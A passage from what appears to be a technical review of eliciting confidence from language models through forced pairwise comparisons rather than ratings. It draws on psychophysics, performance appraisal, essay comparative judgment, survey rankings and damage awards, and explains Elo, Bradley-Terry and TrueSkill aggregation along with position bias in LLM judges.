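The model remains disputed. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) objected in *Is absolute identification always relative?* that it does not predict how long people take to reply. They also found that people were more accurate after a large jump between items, which the model could reproduce only by getting other results wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this improvement when its parameters are better estimated, but conceded that the predicted improvement is too small. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two further experiments as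 evidence against the model.

A person's rating depends partly on the items rated before it. A language model that scores many answers in one conversation could have the same problem. If the clinic scores each answer in a separate call, earlier answers can't influence the score.

### When a comparison beats two ratings

Suppose a model's answers A and B deserve confidence *v*(A) and *v*(B). Each rating also contains a shift *b* in how the model uses the scale at that moment and some noise *e* specific to the item:

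- rating of A = *v*(A) + *b*₁ + *e*(A)
- rating of B = *v*(B) + *b*₂ + *e*(B)

Subtracting one rating from the other leaves the true difference plus (*b*₁ − *b*₂) plus (*e*(A) − *e*(B)). In a side-by-side comparison, both answers get the same shift, which cancels, but the item noise of both remains. Let β² be the variance of the shift, ρ the correlation between the shifts in the two ratings, ε² the variance of the item noise in a rating, and τ² its variance in a comparison. The total noise is then

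- from two ratings: 2β²(1 − ρ) + 2ε²
- from one comparison: 2τ²

The comparison is more likely to find the right order when τ² < ε² + β²(1 − ρ).

For example, suppose the answer about the booster deserves a confidence of 85 and the answer about the rash 75, and the shift and the item noise each have a standard deviation of 10. If the shift varies independently between ratings, the ratings put the two answers in the right order 69% of the time, while a comparison with the same item noise does so 76% of the time. If the shift is the same in both ratings, they also reach 76%, because a constant shift doesn't change the order of the scores. A comparison can also lose its advantage if it is noisier, perhaps because the model has to process two long questions at once. In this example, the advantage disappears when the comparison's item noise reaches a standard deviation of 14.

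Comparing is harder to justify when the aim is to judge one answer against a fixed standard. A single rating has noise β² + ε², while comparing the answer with a reference answer of known reliability has noise 2τ², because the reference adds its own item noise. If item noise is equal in both formats, comparing is less noisy only when the shift varies more than the item noise does.

A bias that affects only one item does not cancel in a comparison. Suppose the model has learned something false about rashes, which adds 20 points to its confidence in that answer. Its confidence is now 95 for the rash and 85 for the booster, so a single comparison favors the wrong answer 76% of the time. Repeating the comparison and taking the majority makes the wrong answer win more often, because it averages out the noise but leaves the bias.

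The classic reason for preferring comparisons to ratings is that they remove shifts in how someone uses the scale. This reason may be weaker for one language model than for a panel of people, because with a fixed prompt the shift may hardly vary between answers. Meyer and colleagues found that rewording the confidence question changed the scores noticeably, but a clinic that keeps one wording applies it to every answer. Comparisons could still work better by breaking ties between coarse scores, or if judging two answers together reduces the item noise. Experiments are needed to test both possibilities.

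### Comparing and scoring on a fixed budget

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran such experiments with people. They gave seven tasks to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, with 100 workers for each task. At random, a worker either gave each item a number or chose the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher one, counting ties as half an error. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published revised results:

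| Task | Errors: comparing | Errors: scoring | Median time: comparing / scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
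| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

The last two tasks have no right answers, so their "errors" are the share of choices on which workers disagreed. Direct comparison did better in six of the seven tasks, but the gap was larger than four percentage points only for circles and piano notes. The 2014 version reported a much larger gap for distances, with 17% errors from comparisons and 46% from scores.

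Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare and score items in different ways. If people compared two items by first giving each a number, asking for the comparison directly should not reduce errors. But ties between rounded scores may account for part of the difference in errors.

The difference in time is also less impressive than it looks. The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalyzes all the tasks except the circles, suggest that workers who compared gave one reply for every two items. In these six tasks, one comparison took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as one score. The reanalysis also found stronger statistical evidence that the two formats produce different choices in the more subjective tasks (ages, taglines and search results), but this does not show which format is more accurate.

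Shah and colleagues estimated the true values by combining the replies of five workers at a time. Comparisons gave a smaller squared error than scores for distances (.168 against .330) and piano notes (.444 against .508), but scores did slightly better for spelling mistakes (.350 against .358). The result for distances is doubtful. The order estimated from the scores had a rank correlation of only .085 with the true order, so about 46% of the pairs were in the wrong order. That matches the 46% error rate that the researchers later revised to 20%, but the 2015 paper reprints the estimates unchanged.

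Their theory describes how the errors shrink with more judgments. If *n* scores are spread evenly over *d* items, and each score has independent normal noise with variance σ², then each item gets *n*/*d* scores and the average squared error of its estimated value is σ² × *d*/*n*. If the *n* judgments are instead comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the error is also proportional to *d*/*n*, but with a different multiplier. With enough judgments, which format gives the smaller error therefore depends on the noise and on how widely the true values are spread, not on the number of items or judgments.

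The theory assumes that the noise is normal and equally large for every item, that its size is known, that the values lie within known limits, and that the researcher chooses the pairs in advance. Even then, it gives no usable cutoff. When the limit on the values equals the standard deviation of the noise, the 2014 bounds allow the multiplier for comparisons to be anywhere from about 0.00002 to 10,000 times the noise variance. Shah and colleagues recommend testing both formats on a few items with known answers.

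The rule can be made more precise for items of nearly equal value. One comparison then carries 2/π, or 64%, of the information in a numerical estimate of the same difference, because it gives only the direction. In the notation above, if the shift varies independently between ratings, comparisons estimate the values better than an equal number of ratings when 1.57τ² < β² + ε². If the item noise is the same in both formats, the variance of the shift must be more than 57% of the variance of the item noise. When values are far apart, comparisons give less information about the distances, because nearly all comparisons of a given pair have the same result.

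### Scores from raters with unknown scales

When raters use a scale differently, keeping only each rater's ranking of the items can discard useful information. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that this is true even if nothing is known about how the raters differ.

In Wang and Shah's simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Each reviewer may distort the scale in any way, as long as she would always give a better paper a higher score. Since nobody has seen both papers, there is no ranking to use, and a guess about which is better is right half of the time. Choosing the paper with the higher score can't guarantee better accuracy than guessing, because one reviewer may be so lenient that whichever paper she scores always wins. Wang and Shah prove that every fixed rule has a weakness of this kind.

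A randomized rule does better. It chooses the paper with the higher score with probability (1 + *w*)/2, where *w* grows with the gap *g* between the scores, for instance *w* = *g*/(1 + *g*). Suppose the papers deserve .8 and .2, one reviewer reports the true values, and a lenient reviewer adds 1. If the lenient reviewer has the better paper, the scores are 1.8 and .2, and the rule is right 81% of the time. If she has the worse paper, the scores are 1.2 and .8, and the rule is right 36% of the time. The average is 58%. The rule works because the gap is larger when the lenient reviewer has the better paper, so it is more likely to choose the higher score when that score belongs to the better paper.

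The rule is only a small improvement on guessing. In a simulation with one reviewer who always added 1, it made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. When both reviewers were perfectly calibrated, it made about 25% fewer, but choosing the higher score would have made none.

Wang and Shah extend the result to longer lists in which each reviewer scores two items, assuming that every true order is equally likely. Their main theorems assume that scores have no random noise and agree with the order the reviewer would have given, although an appendix extends the simplest case to noisy scores. They note that scores and orderings can disagree in quick online tasks, where comparing items is often easier and faster than scoring them. Their theorems are therefore compatible with the results of Shah and colleagues, who collected comparisons and scores from different people and found different amounts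 of error in the two.

The advantage Wang and Shah report comes from combining raters. A consistent distortion of one model's scale leaves the order of its scores unchanged, so the result is more relevant to a clinic that pools scores from several models than to one that uses a single model.

### Confidence forced choice

So far the people in these experiments have judged tones, handwriting and distances. Confidence forced choice applies comparison to their confidence in their own decisions. Barthelmé and Mamassian used the method in 2009, and Mamassian and de Gardelle (2022), in *Modeling Perceptual Confidence and the Confidence Forced-Choice Paradigm*, describe a typical version:

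1. A person watches a cloud of moving dots and decides whether it is drifting to the left or right of a reference direction.
2. She makes the same decision about a second cloud.
3. She picks the decision in which she is more confident.
4. After many such pairs, the researcher compares the accuracy of the decisions she chose with that of the decisions she declined, at each level of difficulty.

If she picks at random, the two groups are equally accurate. If she has some insight into her own accuracy, the chosen decisions are better. Comparing them at equal difficulty avoids giving her credit for merely noticing which cloud was easier. (For deferral, recognizing the easier question is worth credit too.)

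The method can also measure AUROC without any ratings. If a person is right in a share *a* of her decisions and the pairs are random, then

AUROC = ½ + (accuracy of chosen − accuracy of declined) / (4*a*(1 − *a*))

Suppose an observer is right 75% of the time overall, 83% on the decisions she chose and 67% on those she declined. Her AUROC is .5 + .16/.75, or .71.

Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, used the method to find out what people base their confidence on. Observers saw a few dots drawn at random around a hidden center and judged whether that center was left or right of the middle of the screen. The center could be in any of seven positions, up to 4 degrees to either side. There were either two or five dots, with three levels of spread, giving six levels of uncertainty. After every two judgments, observers reported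 which one they were surer of. The researchers wanted to include easy judgments, which people might always give the highest rating if asked to rate their confidence. A forced choice still separates two judgments that would both get the top rating, which makes the method attractive for language models that rate most of their answers 90 or above.

Two kinds of model fit most observers best. Some observers seemed to combine visible cues, such as the number of dots and their spread. Others seemed to use the distance between the perceived center and the middle of the screen, adjusted for uncertainty. Few behaved as if they were calculating the probability of being right. Because a coding error repeated some sessions up to five times, the researchers could check whether people made the same choice about identical pairs. People were more consistent than the best-fitting models predicted, so the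 models are incomplete. A language model could likewise base its comparisons on signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic or length, but this would work only as long as those signs correlate with its errors.

De Gardelle and Mamassian (2014) tested whether people can compare confidence across tasks. Participants judged either the orientation of a striped patch or the fineness of its stripes, then compared their confidence in two judgments of the same kind or of different kinds. They did about as well across tasks as within one, which suggests that people represent confidence in a form that does not depend on the task. A clinic's model would need a similar ability to compare its confidence in an answer about a vaccine with its confidence in one about a rash.

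### Why a forced choice cannot measure overconfidence

Confidence ratings reflect both a person's insight into her own accuracy and her general tendency to feel or sound sure. A forced choice, where she picks the decision she is more confident in from a pair, removes the effect of that tendency. If her confidence rises by 20 points on every decision, she still picks the same decision from each pair. Mamassian (2020) counts this as a benefit in *Confidence Forced-Choice and Other Metaperceptual Tasks*, because researchers can study insight separately from the tendency.

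For the same reason, the method cannot measure overconfidence. Two people who are each right 75% of the time can make identical choices even if one feels 95% sure on average and the other 60%.

Comparisons across tasks recover part of the missing information. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions about vaccines and 80% of questions about rashes, and both sets are equally varied in difficulty. If we pair questions from the two sets and the model is more confident in its vaccine answer in 70% of pairs, it is probably overconfident about vaccines relative to rashes. The comparisons would look the same whether it was overconfident about both topics or underconfident about both.

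Mamassian and de Gardelle also define confidence as a person's estimate of how consistently she would make the same decision again, not of whether the decision is correct. Someone fooled by an optical illusion may be confidently wrong every time, yet by this definition she is not overconfident. The definition suits research on perception, where the error lies in what she sees, but a clinic needs to catch these repeated errors.

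The method also has a drawback for participants, who have to remember how sure they were of the first decision while making the second. Mamassian and de Gardelle consider it unclear whether this is harder than remembering what each point on a rating scale stands for. A language model that sees both questions and answers in one prompt does not have to remember them, though it still has to assess both.

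### How reliable measures based on ratings are

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tests confidence ratings, the main alternative to forced choice. It uses six large datasets of two-choice tasks to assess 17 measures, including AUROC and the M-ratio, of how well people's ratings separate their right decisions from their wrong ones.

To check whether the measures respond to a real loss of insight, Rahnev altered a small share of the ratings, lowering confidence by one point where the person was right and raising it by one point where the person was wrong. All 17 measures fell. But with 2% of the ratings altered, they fell by an average of only 0.35 standard deviations when calculated from 50 decisions, and 1.04 when calculated from 400. Detecting a small difference in insight therefore takes hundreds of decisions, many more than the 99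 questions in Meyer and colleagues' comparison of ways to ask a model for its confidence.

Many of the measures also depended strongly on how well people did the task. The measures gave very similar results for two halves of the same data, but most did not for the same person on different occasions. A person with unusually good insight in one session may have only average insight in the next. All 17 measures use ratings, so the study does not show whether forced choices would give more stable results.

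## Forced ranking of people, work and values

Employers, schools and survey researchers have used both rating and ranking for decades, often with more at stake than in perception experiments. Their experience shows what happens when people must rank things without ties.

### Ratings bunched at the top

In 2009 The New Teacher Project, an American education group, reported that schools failed to recognize differences between good and bad teachers. Many states then reformed their teacher evaluations. Kraft and Gilmour (2017), in *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, collected the new ratings from 24 of those states. In the vast majority, fewer than 1% of teachers were rated "unsatisfactory". The share rated above "proficient" ranged from 6% in one state to 62% in another. Teachers are unlikely to differ that much between states, so readers can learn little about a teacher from a "proficient" rating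 unless they also know how generous the state's ratings are.

Managers have reasons to rate generously. A low rating can keep someone from getting a raise, and the manager has to explain it in person. Language models also score most of their answers near the top, but not necessarily for similar reasons.

One remedy is to rate each employee against the others, for instance on a scale whose midpoint is the average employee. In *Is It All Relative?*, Goffin and Olson (2011) review research from several branches of psychology and conclude that such comparative ratings are often more valid than absolute ones. Unlike forced rankings, comparative ratings still let two employees get the same rating, so this evidence supports comparing people more than it supports forbidding ties.

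The advantage also depends on what the ratings are for. Wagner and Goffin (1997), in *Differences in Accuracy of Absolute and Comparative Performance-Appraisal Methods*, distinguished four kinds of accuracy:

- elevation, or accuracy about the overall average of all the ratings
- differential elevation, or accuracy about each person's average, and so about who is better overall
- stereotype accuracy, or accuracy about the group's average on each skill
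- differential accuracy, or accuracy about each person's particular strengths and weaknesses

In the thesis behind that study, *Accuracy measures of absolute and relative performance*, Wagner had 80 psychology students watch four videotaped lecturers and rate them a day later in both formats. The comparative ratings were more accurate on the last two measures, which is useful for advising a lecturer on what to improve, but deciding which lecturer to promote depends mostly on differential elevation. Broad items gave better accuracy on the first two measures, and items about specific behavior gave better accuracy on the last two. Comparative formats often use broad items, so researchers who don't vary the items separately could mistake their effect for an effect of comparing.

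### Forced distributions

A forced distribution fixes the share of people who get each grade, for instance 20% at the top, 70% in the middle and 10% at the bottom. This stops a manager from rating everyone excellent, but also from rating everyone competent when they all are.

Suppose 10% of a company's employees do poor work, these poor performers are spread randomly across teams of ten, and each manager must put one person in the bottom grade. Since 35% of the teams have no poor performer, 35% of the people in the bottom grade are doing acceptable work, even if every manager ranks her team perfectly. Another 26% of the teams have two or more poor performers, and only one on each team gets the bottom grade. If the company instead compares people in groups of 100 and puts ten from each group in the bottom grade, the share wrongly placed there falls to about 12%. In *Reactions to different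 types of forced distribution performance evaluation systems*, Blume, Baldwin and Rubin (2009) distinguish these systems by four features, which are the size of the comparison group, the consequences for low performers, the extra rewards for top performers and the frequency of feedback.

In two experiments, Bull, Schleicher and Green (2008), in *Rater Reactions to Forced Distribution Rating Systems*, found that raters considered a forced distribution harder to use and less fair than an ordinary rating scale. Raters found it especially difficult and unfair when employees performed similarly, and when the ratings were used for administrative purposes. In *Absolute vs Relative Performance Rating Formats*, participants in studies of 208 and 393 people also judged absolute formats fairer than relative ones.

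The usual defense of forced ranking is that people work harder when grades differ. Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2010), in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, ran an experiment in which supervisors' ratings determined workers' bonuses. Productivity was about 8% higher when supervisors had to give differentiated grades. The benefit may not extend to work that is hard to measure. Cardinaels and Feichter (2021), in *Forced Rating Systems from Employee and Supervisor Perspectives*, used a creative task and found no difference in performance or effort between forced and free ratings. Both results are about how grades affect the people who get them. A forced distribution could raise productivity even if it made grades less accurate, provided workers believed that effort would improve their chances of a good grade.

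### Comparing students' essays

Two examiners may agree on which essay is better and still give different marks because one is stricter. In comparative judgment, examiners see two essays at a time and choose the better one, and a statistical model in the tradition of Thurstone's law turns many such choices into a score for each essay. The editorial *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement* gives the standard defense that strictness can't affect a choice between two essays, and that each score combines the views of several examiners. *Comparative judgement in education research* (2023) adds the practical argument that developing a conventional scale can take a lot of time and money without producing reliable results.

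Early reports were impressive. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of .97. The figure comes from a statistic called scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in the scores reflects real differences:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

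If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 1, the reliability is .75.

The geography study used adaptive pairing, in which a computer pairs essays that seem close in quality from the results so far. This saves effort because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one reveals little. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing inflates the statistic, which can exceed .8 even when the choices are random.

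Suppose all the essays are equally good and the examiners choose by tossing a coin. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck. The computer then pairs them with other lucky essays, so each further win looks like a win over a strong opponent. It rarely pairs lucky essays with unlucky ones, although those comparisons would do most to correct the error. The scores spread out, and the formula counts the spread as real differences in quality. The geography examiners did not choose at random, so their ranking probably had some value, but .97 is not a trustworthy measure of how much.

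A more direct check is to divide the examiners into two groups, calculate scores separately from each group's choices, and correlate the two sets of scores. Random choices would give a correlation near zero, provided that neither group's choices affect which pairs the other group sees. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, report that this split-halves method and scale separation are both widely used, so "reliability" may refer to different measures in different studies.

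Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, combined 49 assessments to find out how many comparisons are needed for a reliable ranking. Each piece of work had to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of .70, and in 26 to 37 for .90. Since every comparison involves two pieces, 100 essays would take 500 to 700 comparisons for .70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for .90. Assessments were more likely to reach a point of sharply diminishing returns from further comparisons when the judges were experts or fellow students than when they were novices.

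High reliability means that the order is repeatable, but examiners could agree because they all favor long essays or neat handwriting. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) question the two main reasons for considering the method valid, which are that people compare better than they rate and that the result distills the view of experts. They argue that the literature treats the psychology behind the method superficially. In *The validity of comparative judgement*, Jones and Inglis (2023) defend the method with findings on validity and reliability from a decade of research that Jones led. The experiments with tones, circles and distances support Kelly and colleagues' criticism of the psychology, because the advantage of comparing varied greatly from task to task, so whether it holds for essays has to be tested on essays.

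Comparative judgement may outperform ordinary marking only because more examiners read each essay. A ranking may draw on ten or more readings per essay, while ordinary marking often relies on one. If a single mark has a reliability of .4, the standard formula for averaging independent marks gives the mean of twelve a reliability of .89. A fair test therefore gives both methods a similar number of readings. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* examines this question using 150 essays from an English school examination that examiners had both marked and compared. The same confound can arise with a language model if an experiment uses twenty comparisons per answer but only one stated score.

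### Ranking what people value

Surveys of values have a version of the leniency problem. Parents asked how important honesty, good manners and hard work are in a child tend to say that all are very important, so many researchers ask for a ranking instead. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985), compared ratings and rankings using the 1980 General Social Survey, a large interview survey of American adults.

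The working paper *The Measurement of Values for Children* describes the experiment. Interviewers showed parents a list of 13 qualities. At random, 655 parents picked the three most desirable and the best of those, then the three least important and the last of those. Another 318 rated each quality on a five-point scale. The formats gave nearly the same average order, with a rank correlation of .966, but a different impression of how much parents cared about the qualities near the bottom:

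| Quality | Ranked among the top three | Rated "extremely important" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66% | 66% |
| Has good sense | 41% | 40% |
| Obeys parents | 32% | 45% |
| Neat and clean | 6% | 25% |
| Good student | 6% | 24% |
| Acts as a boy or girl should | 3% | 25% |

A quarter of the parents who could rate the qualities freely gave cleanliness the highest rating, though it looks unimportant from the rankings alone. On average, the parents who rated freely called 4.4 of the 13 qualities extremely important, while those who had to rank them could put only three at the top.

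Rankings and ratings also showed different relationships between the values. Parents who ranked obedience, manners and cleanliness high tended to rank judgment, responsibility and curiosity low, as if conformity and independence were opposites. In the ratings, the two groups of qualities correlated positively, at .68. The working paper suggests that some parents rate everything highly, which makes all the ratings rise and fall together, and that rankings are better because they remove the effect of this habit. But some parents may sincerely value both obedience and curiosity more than other parents do, and a ranking removes that difference too.

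Ranking also creates negative correlations on its own. If *p* qualities share a fixed total and vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1/(*p* − 1), which is −.08 for 13 qualities. This is too small to explain the whole contrast, but some opposition would appear even if parents ranked the qualities at random.

The best evidence for the rankings is that education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the differences between parents in the rankings, measured on a scale from conformity to independence, and 27% in the ratings. However, *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) found ratings more valid, so the survey experiment did not settle the question. The working paper also cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long as rating.

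### Scores with a fixed total

In the survey, each parent's top quality got 5 points, the next two got 4 each, the middle seven got 3 each, the next two got 2 each, and the last got 1. Every parent's points therefore add up to 39, whether the parent cares strongly about all 13 qualities or none. Psychologists call scores with a fixed total ipsative.

Ipsative scores describe a person's priorities, but comparing them between people can give absurd results. Suppose Ana and Ben take a personality test, and their true levels on a ten-point scale are as follows:

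| Trait | Ana: level / ranking points | Ben: level / ranking points |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 9 / 3 | 3 / 1 |
| Sociable | 8 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Careful | 7 / 1 | 5 / 3 |

Ana is more careful than Ben, but Ben gets 3 points for carefulness and Ana gets 1, because it is his strongest trait and her weakest. An employer who hired on this score would choose the less careful person. The same problem arises when comparing two language models that each rank their own answers.

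Test makers accept this problem because making job applicants choose between statements such as "I am careful" and "I am sociable" stops them from claiming every virtue, as they could if they rated themselves. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) presents three methods for recovering the zero point that comparisons leave out.

Ratings also depend partly on the group. In five experiments, *How are personality judgments made?* found that people rated the same person's personality differently depending on how that person's behavior ranked in a reference group and where it fell in the group's range. This happened with a seven-point scale, a 990-point allocation task and a choice between two replies. In simulated workplaces, the reference group also changed whom people hired and how large a bonus they gave. Ratings from two populations may therefore be no more comparable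 than two rankings.

### Damage awards and the choice of scale

People can agree about a set of cases and still give very different answers because of the scale they have to use. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) studies punitive damages, the money an American jury can order a wrongdoer to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment for lawyers.

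The participants were 899 registered voters from Travis County, Texas. Each judged ten cases in which a customer sued a company over an injury. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, from 0 to 6, and a second rated how severely to punish it, also from 0 to 6. A third group set an amount in dollars. The researchers then drew simulated juries at random and took each jury's median as its verdict. They did this repeatedly for all 28 versions of the cases and measured how well one set of juries agreed with another:

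| Judgment | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | .87 | .95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | .89 | .97 |
| Dollars | .42 | .80 |

A dollar scale has a zero but no upper end, so each person has to decide what counts as a large award. One person might award $200,000 in a mild case and $500,000 in a worse one, while another awards $10,000 and $25,000. They agree on the order and the ratio, but the first person's awards are 20 times as large. Psychologists call this scaling without a modulus (a standard case with an agreed number).

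The disagreement would disappear if those two people ranked the cases, but it also nearly disappears when cases are rated from 0 to 6, an absolute scale with both ends labeled. The experiment is therefore evidence against open-ended scales rather than ratings in general. A confidence score from 0 to 1 already has two fixed ends, so the disagreement in the dollar awards gives little reason to replace such scores with comparisons.

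Sunstein and colleagues propose that juries rate the punishment and that courts use a formula to convert the rating into dollars. In their data, this method estimated the public's median award more accurately than asking for dollars did in 25 of 28 cases, typically with less than half the error. The test somewhat favored the formula, because they fitted it to the same cases. Under another proposal, juries would rank the case among example cases chosen in advance. The known examples would tie the ranking to an absolute level, which a ranking alone lacks.

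A few enormous awards can dominate a correlation in dollars, such as the figure of .42. Sunstein and colleagues, whose study received funding from the oil company Exxon, agree that awards are fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, but reply that defendants pay in dollars. The members of the simulated juries also didn't talk to each other. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later study in which about 3,000 people discussed verdicts in groups of six. Discussion raised the awards, and the median of the members' individual judgments predicted the verdict poorly. In 27% of cases, the group's award was at least as high as the highest that any member had favored beforehand.

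Each participant rated one case before seeing the other nine. Cases rated alone got ratings closer to the middle of the scale than cases rated with the others, when serious cases seemed more serious and mild ones milder. Sunstein and colleagues conclude that context helps people tell cases apart. The wider spread could also come partly from the contrast effect that Thurstone described.

### Costs that any judge would face

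Four of these drawbacks come from the format and apply to a language model as much as to a manager. A judge who may not declare a tie has to invent differences between equals. The ranking doesn't show how good any item is in absolute terms, and an item's place depends on what else is in the group. Ranking also takes more work than rating each item once, though for a model this means more computation rather than fatigue. Leniency, resentment, applicants' claims to every virtue and the extra effort people make for a bonus all depend on human motives.

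Much of the case for forced ranking also depends on those motives. A manager who gives everyone top marks may still know who is weakest, and forcing her to choose reveals it. But a model that gives .95 to a hundred answers may have no differences in confidence for a forced choice to reveal. Only checking its choices against the correct answers can show whether the differences are real or invented.

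## Pairwise elicitation and rank aggregation

One forced choice shows which of two answers a model is surer of. To rank a whole batch, someone has to collect many such choices and combine them. Shrivastava and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. The model answers every question in the batch.
2. A program pairs each question with another one, drawn at random.
3. The model sees both questions with its own answers and names the one it is more confident of having answered correctly. It can't declare a tie.
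4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has drawn *n* opponents for every question. The experiments used 5, 10 and 15.
5. A rating method turns the list of winners and losers into one score for each question.

Each question is paired with *n* opponents and also serves as an opponent for other questions about *n* times, so it appears in about 2*n* comparisons, or 30 when *n* is 15. In Verhavert and colleagues' review of essay comparisons, that many would be enough for a reliability of about .90, though the judges were human.

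Step 5 requires more than ordinary sorting because the model doesn't compare every pair and its choices are sometimes circular. Finding the order that contradicts the fewest choices is NP-hard and impractical for large batches, so Shrivastava and colleagues use three approximations from competitive games, treating each question as a player and each comparison as a match.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from chess. Every player starts with the same score *S*, and the scores change after each match. If A beats B, the update is

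- expected chance of A winning: *P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S*(B) − *S*(A)) / *K*))
- new score of A: *S*(A) + *K* × (1 − *P*)
- new score of B: *S*(B) − *K* × (1 − *P*)

An expected win hardly moves the scores, and an upset moves them a lot. (These formulas follow the pseudocode in the paper. An equation in its main text has the two scores the other way round, which would make the stronger player the likelier loser.)

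Shrivastava and colleagues start every question at 1000 points and set *K* to 400. In a first match *P* is .5, so the winner rises by 200 to 1200 and the loser drops by 200 to 800. The expected chance that the winner also wins a rematch is now 1 / (1 + 10⁻¹), or .91. If it wins, it gains only 36 more points. If it loses, it drops by 364 to 836, and the other question rises to 1164.

At that point each question has won once, but the more recent winner is far ahead. If the two matches had come in the opposite order, the scores would be reversed. This happens because *K* is large and sets both the scale of the scores and the size of each step. Chess also uses a scale of 400, but its steps are usually 10 to 40 points. With a step of 20, the first match would move each question's score by 10 points, and the winner's expected chance of winning a rematch would be .53. Using smaller steps, or averaging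 over many shuffled match orders, would make the result depend less on which match came last.

### Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by fitting all the matches at once. Each question has a strength *s*, and the chance that A beats B is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). This is close to Thurstone's law, with a logistic curve in place of the normal curve. Replacing *s* with 10^(*S*/*K*) gives the Elo formula, so the two methods use the same curve, although Shrivastava and colleagues describe them as estimating the chance of winning differently. The methods differ in how they find the scores.

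With *s* written as *e*^θ, the method looks for the values of θ that minimize

−Σ log Pr(winner beats loser) + (λ/2) × Σ θ²

The first sum runs over all matches and is small when the scores make the observed choices likely. The second runs over all questions and pulls the scores toward zero. Without this penalty, a question that won all its matches would have an infinite score, as in Thurstone's law. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) uses pairwise judgments to compare how well models come up with research ideas. When scores would be infinite, it treats their size as meaningless and relies on the ranks.

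Shrivastava and colleagues set λ to .01, a light penalty. After a single match between two questions, the best fit gives the winner a .98 chance of winning a rematch. If each question wins once, both scores are zero, regardless of the order of the wins.

### TrueSkill

TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for online games, also keeps track of how uncertain each score is. A question's skill is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its performance in a match is its skill plus noise with standard deviation β. If A beats B, then

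- *c*² = σ(A)² + σ(B)² + 2β²
- *t* = (μ(A) − μ(B)) / *c*
- μ(A) rises by (σ(A)² / *c*) × φ(*t*) / Φ(*t*)
- μ(B) falls by (σ(B)² / *c*) × φ(*t*) / Φ(*t*)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *t*, and Φ is the area to the left of *t*. The ratio φ/Φ is largest for upsets. Because the change is proportional to σ², a score with little evidence moves further than one with more. Both values of σ shrink after the match. With the default settings (μ = 25, σ = 8.3, β = 4.2) and no ties, a first win moves the two means to 29.2 and 20.8 and reduces each σ to 7.2.

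The table shows how the methods treat the same two matches:

| Method | Chance that A wins next, after A beats B | The same, after B wins the rematch |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, *K* = 400 | .91 | .13 |
| TrueSkill | .76 | .38 |
| Bradley-Terry, λ = .01 | .98 | .50 |

The three methods gave nearly the same results in the experiments of Shrivastava and colleagues, but the choice of method can matter. In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) pooled weaker models' solutions to problems from a mathematics competition and had a judge model compare them in pairs. Choosing the answer with the best Elo rating was right for 41% of the problems, while Bradley-Terry was right for 55% using the same comparisons. Copeland's method, which ranks candidates by their wins and losses, reached 54%. The task was to choose among answers to one question, so the gap may not be the same size for confidence.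 But a clinic could check its Elo ranking against a count of wins without collecting more comparisons, and a large disagreement would be a warning that the ranking depends on the method.

### Choices that follow the position

A model asked which of two questions it is more confident about may pick one because of its position in the prompt. Swapping the questions and asking again would test for this, but Shrivastava and colleagues report no such test. Most of the evidence on position effects comes from models that judge which of two texts is better, and confidence comparisons could be more or less sensitive to order than those judgments.

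Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. Each model judged 1,200 pairs in both orders, once with the article above the summaries and once with it below. The table shows how often a model chose the same position both times, and so contradicted itself:

| Model | Article above: first twice / second twice | Article below: first twice / second twice |
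|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% / 1% | 7% / 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% / 12% | 8% / 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% / 17% | 10% / 36% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19% / 6% | 11% / 12% |

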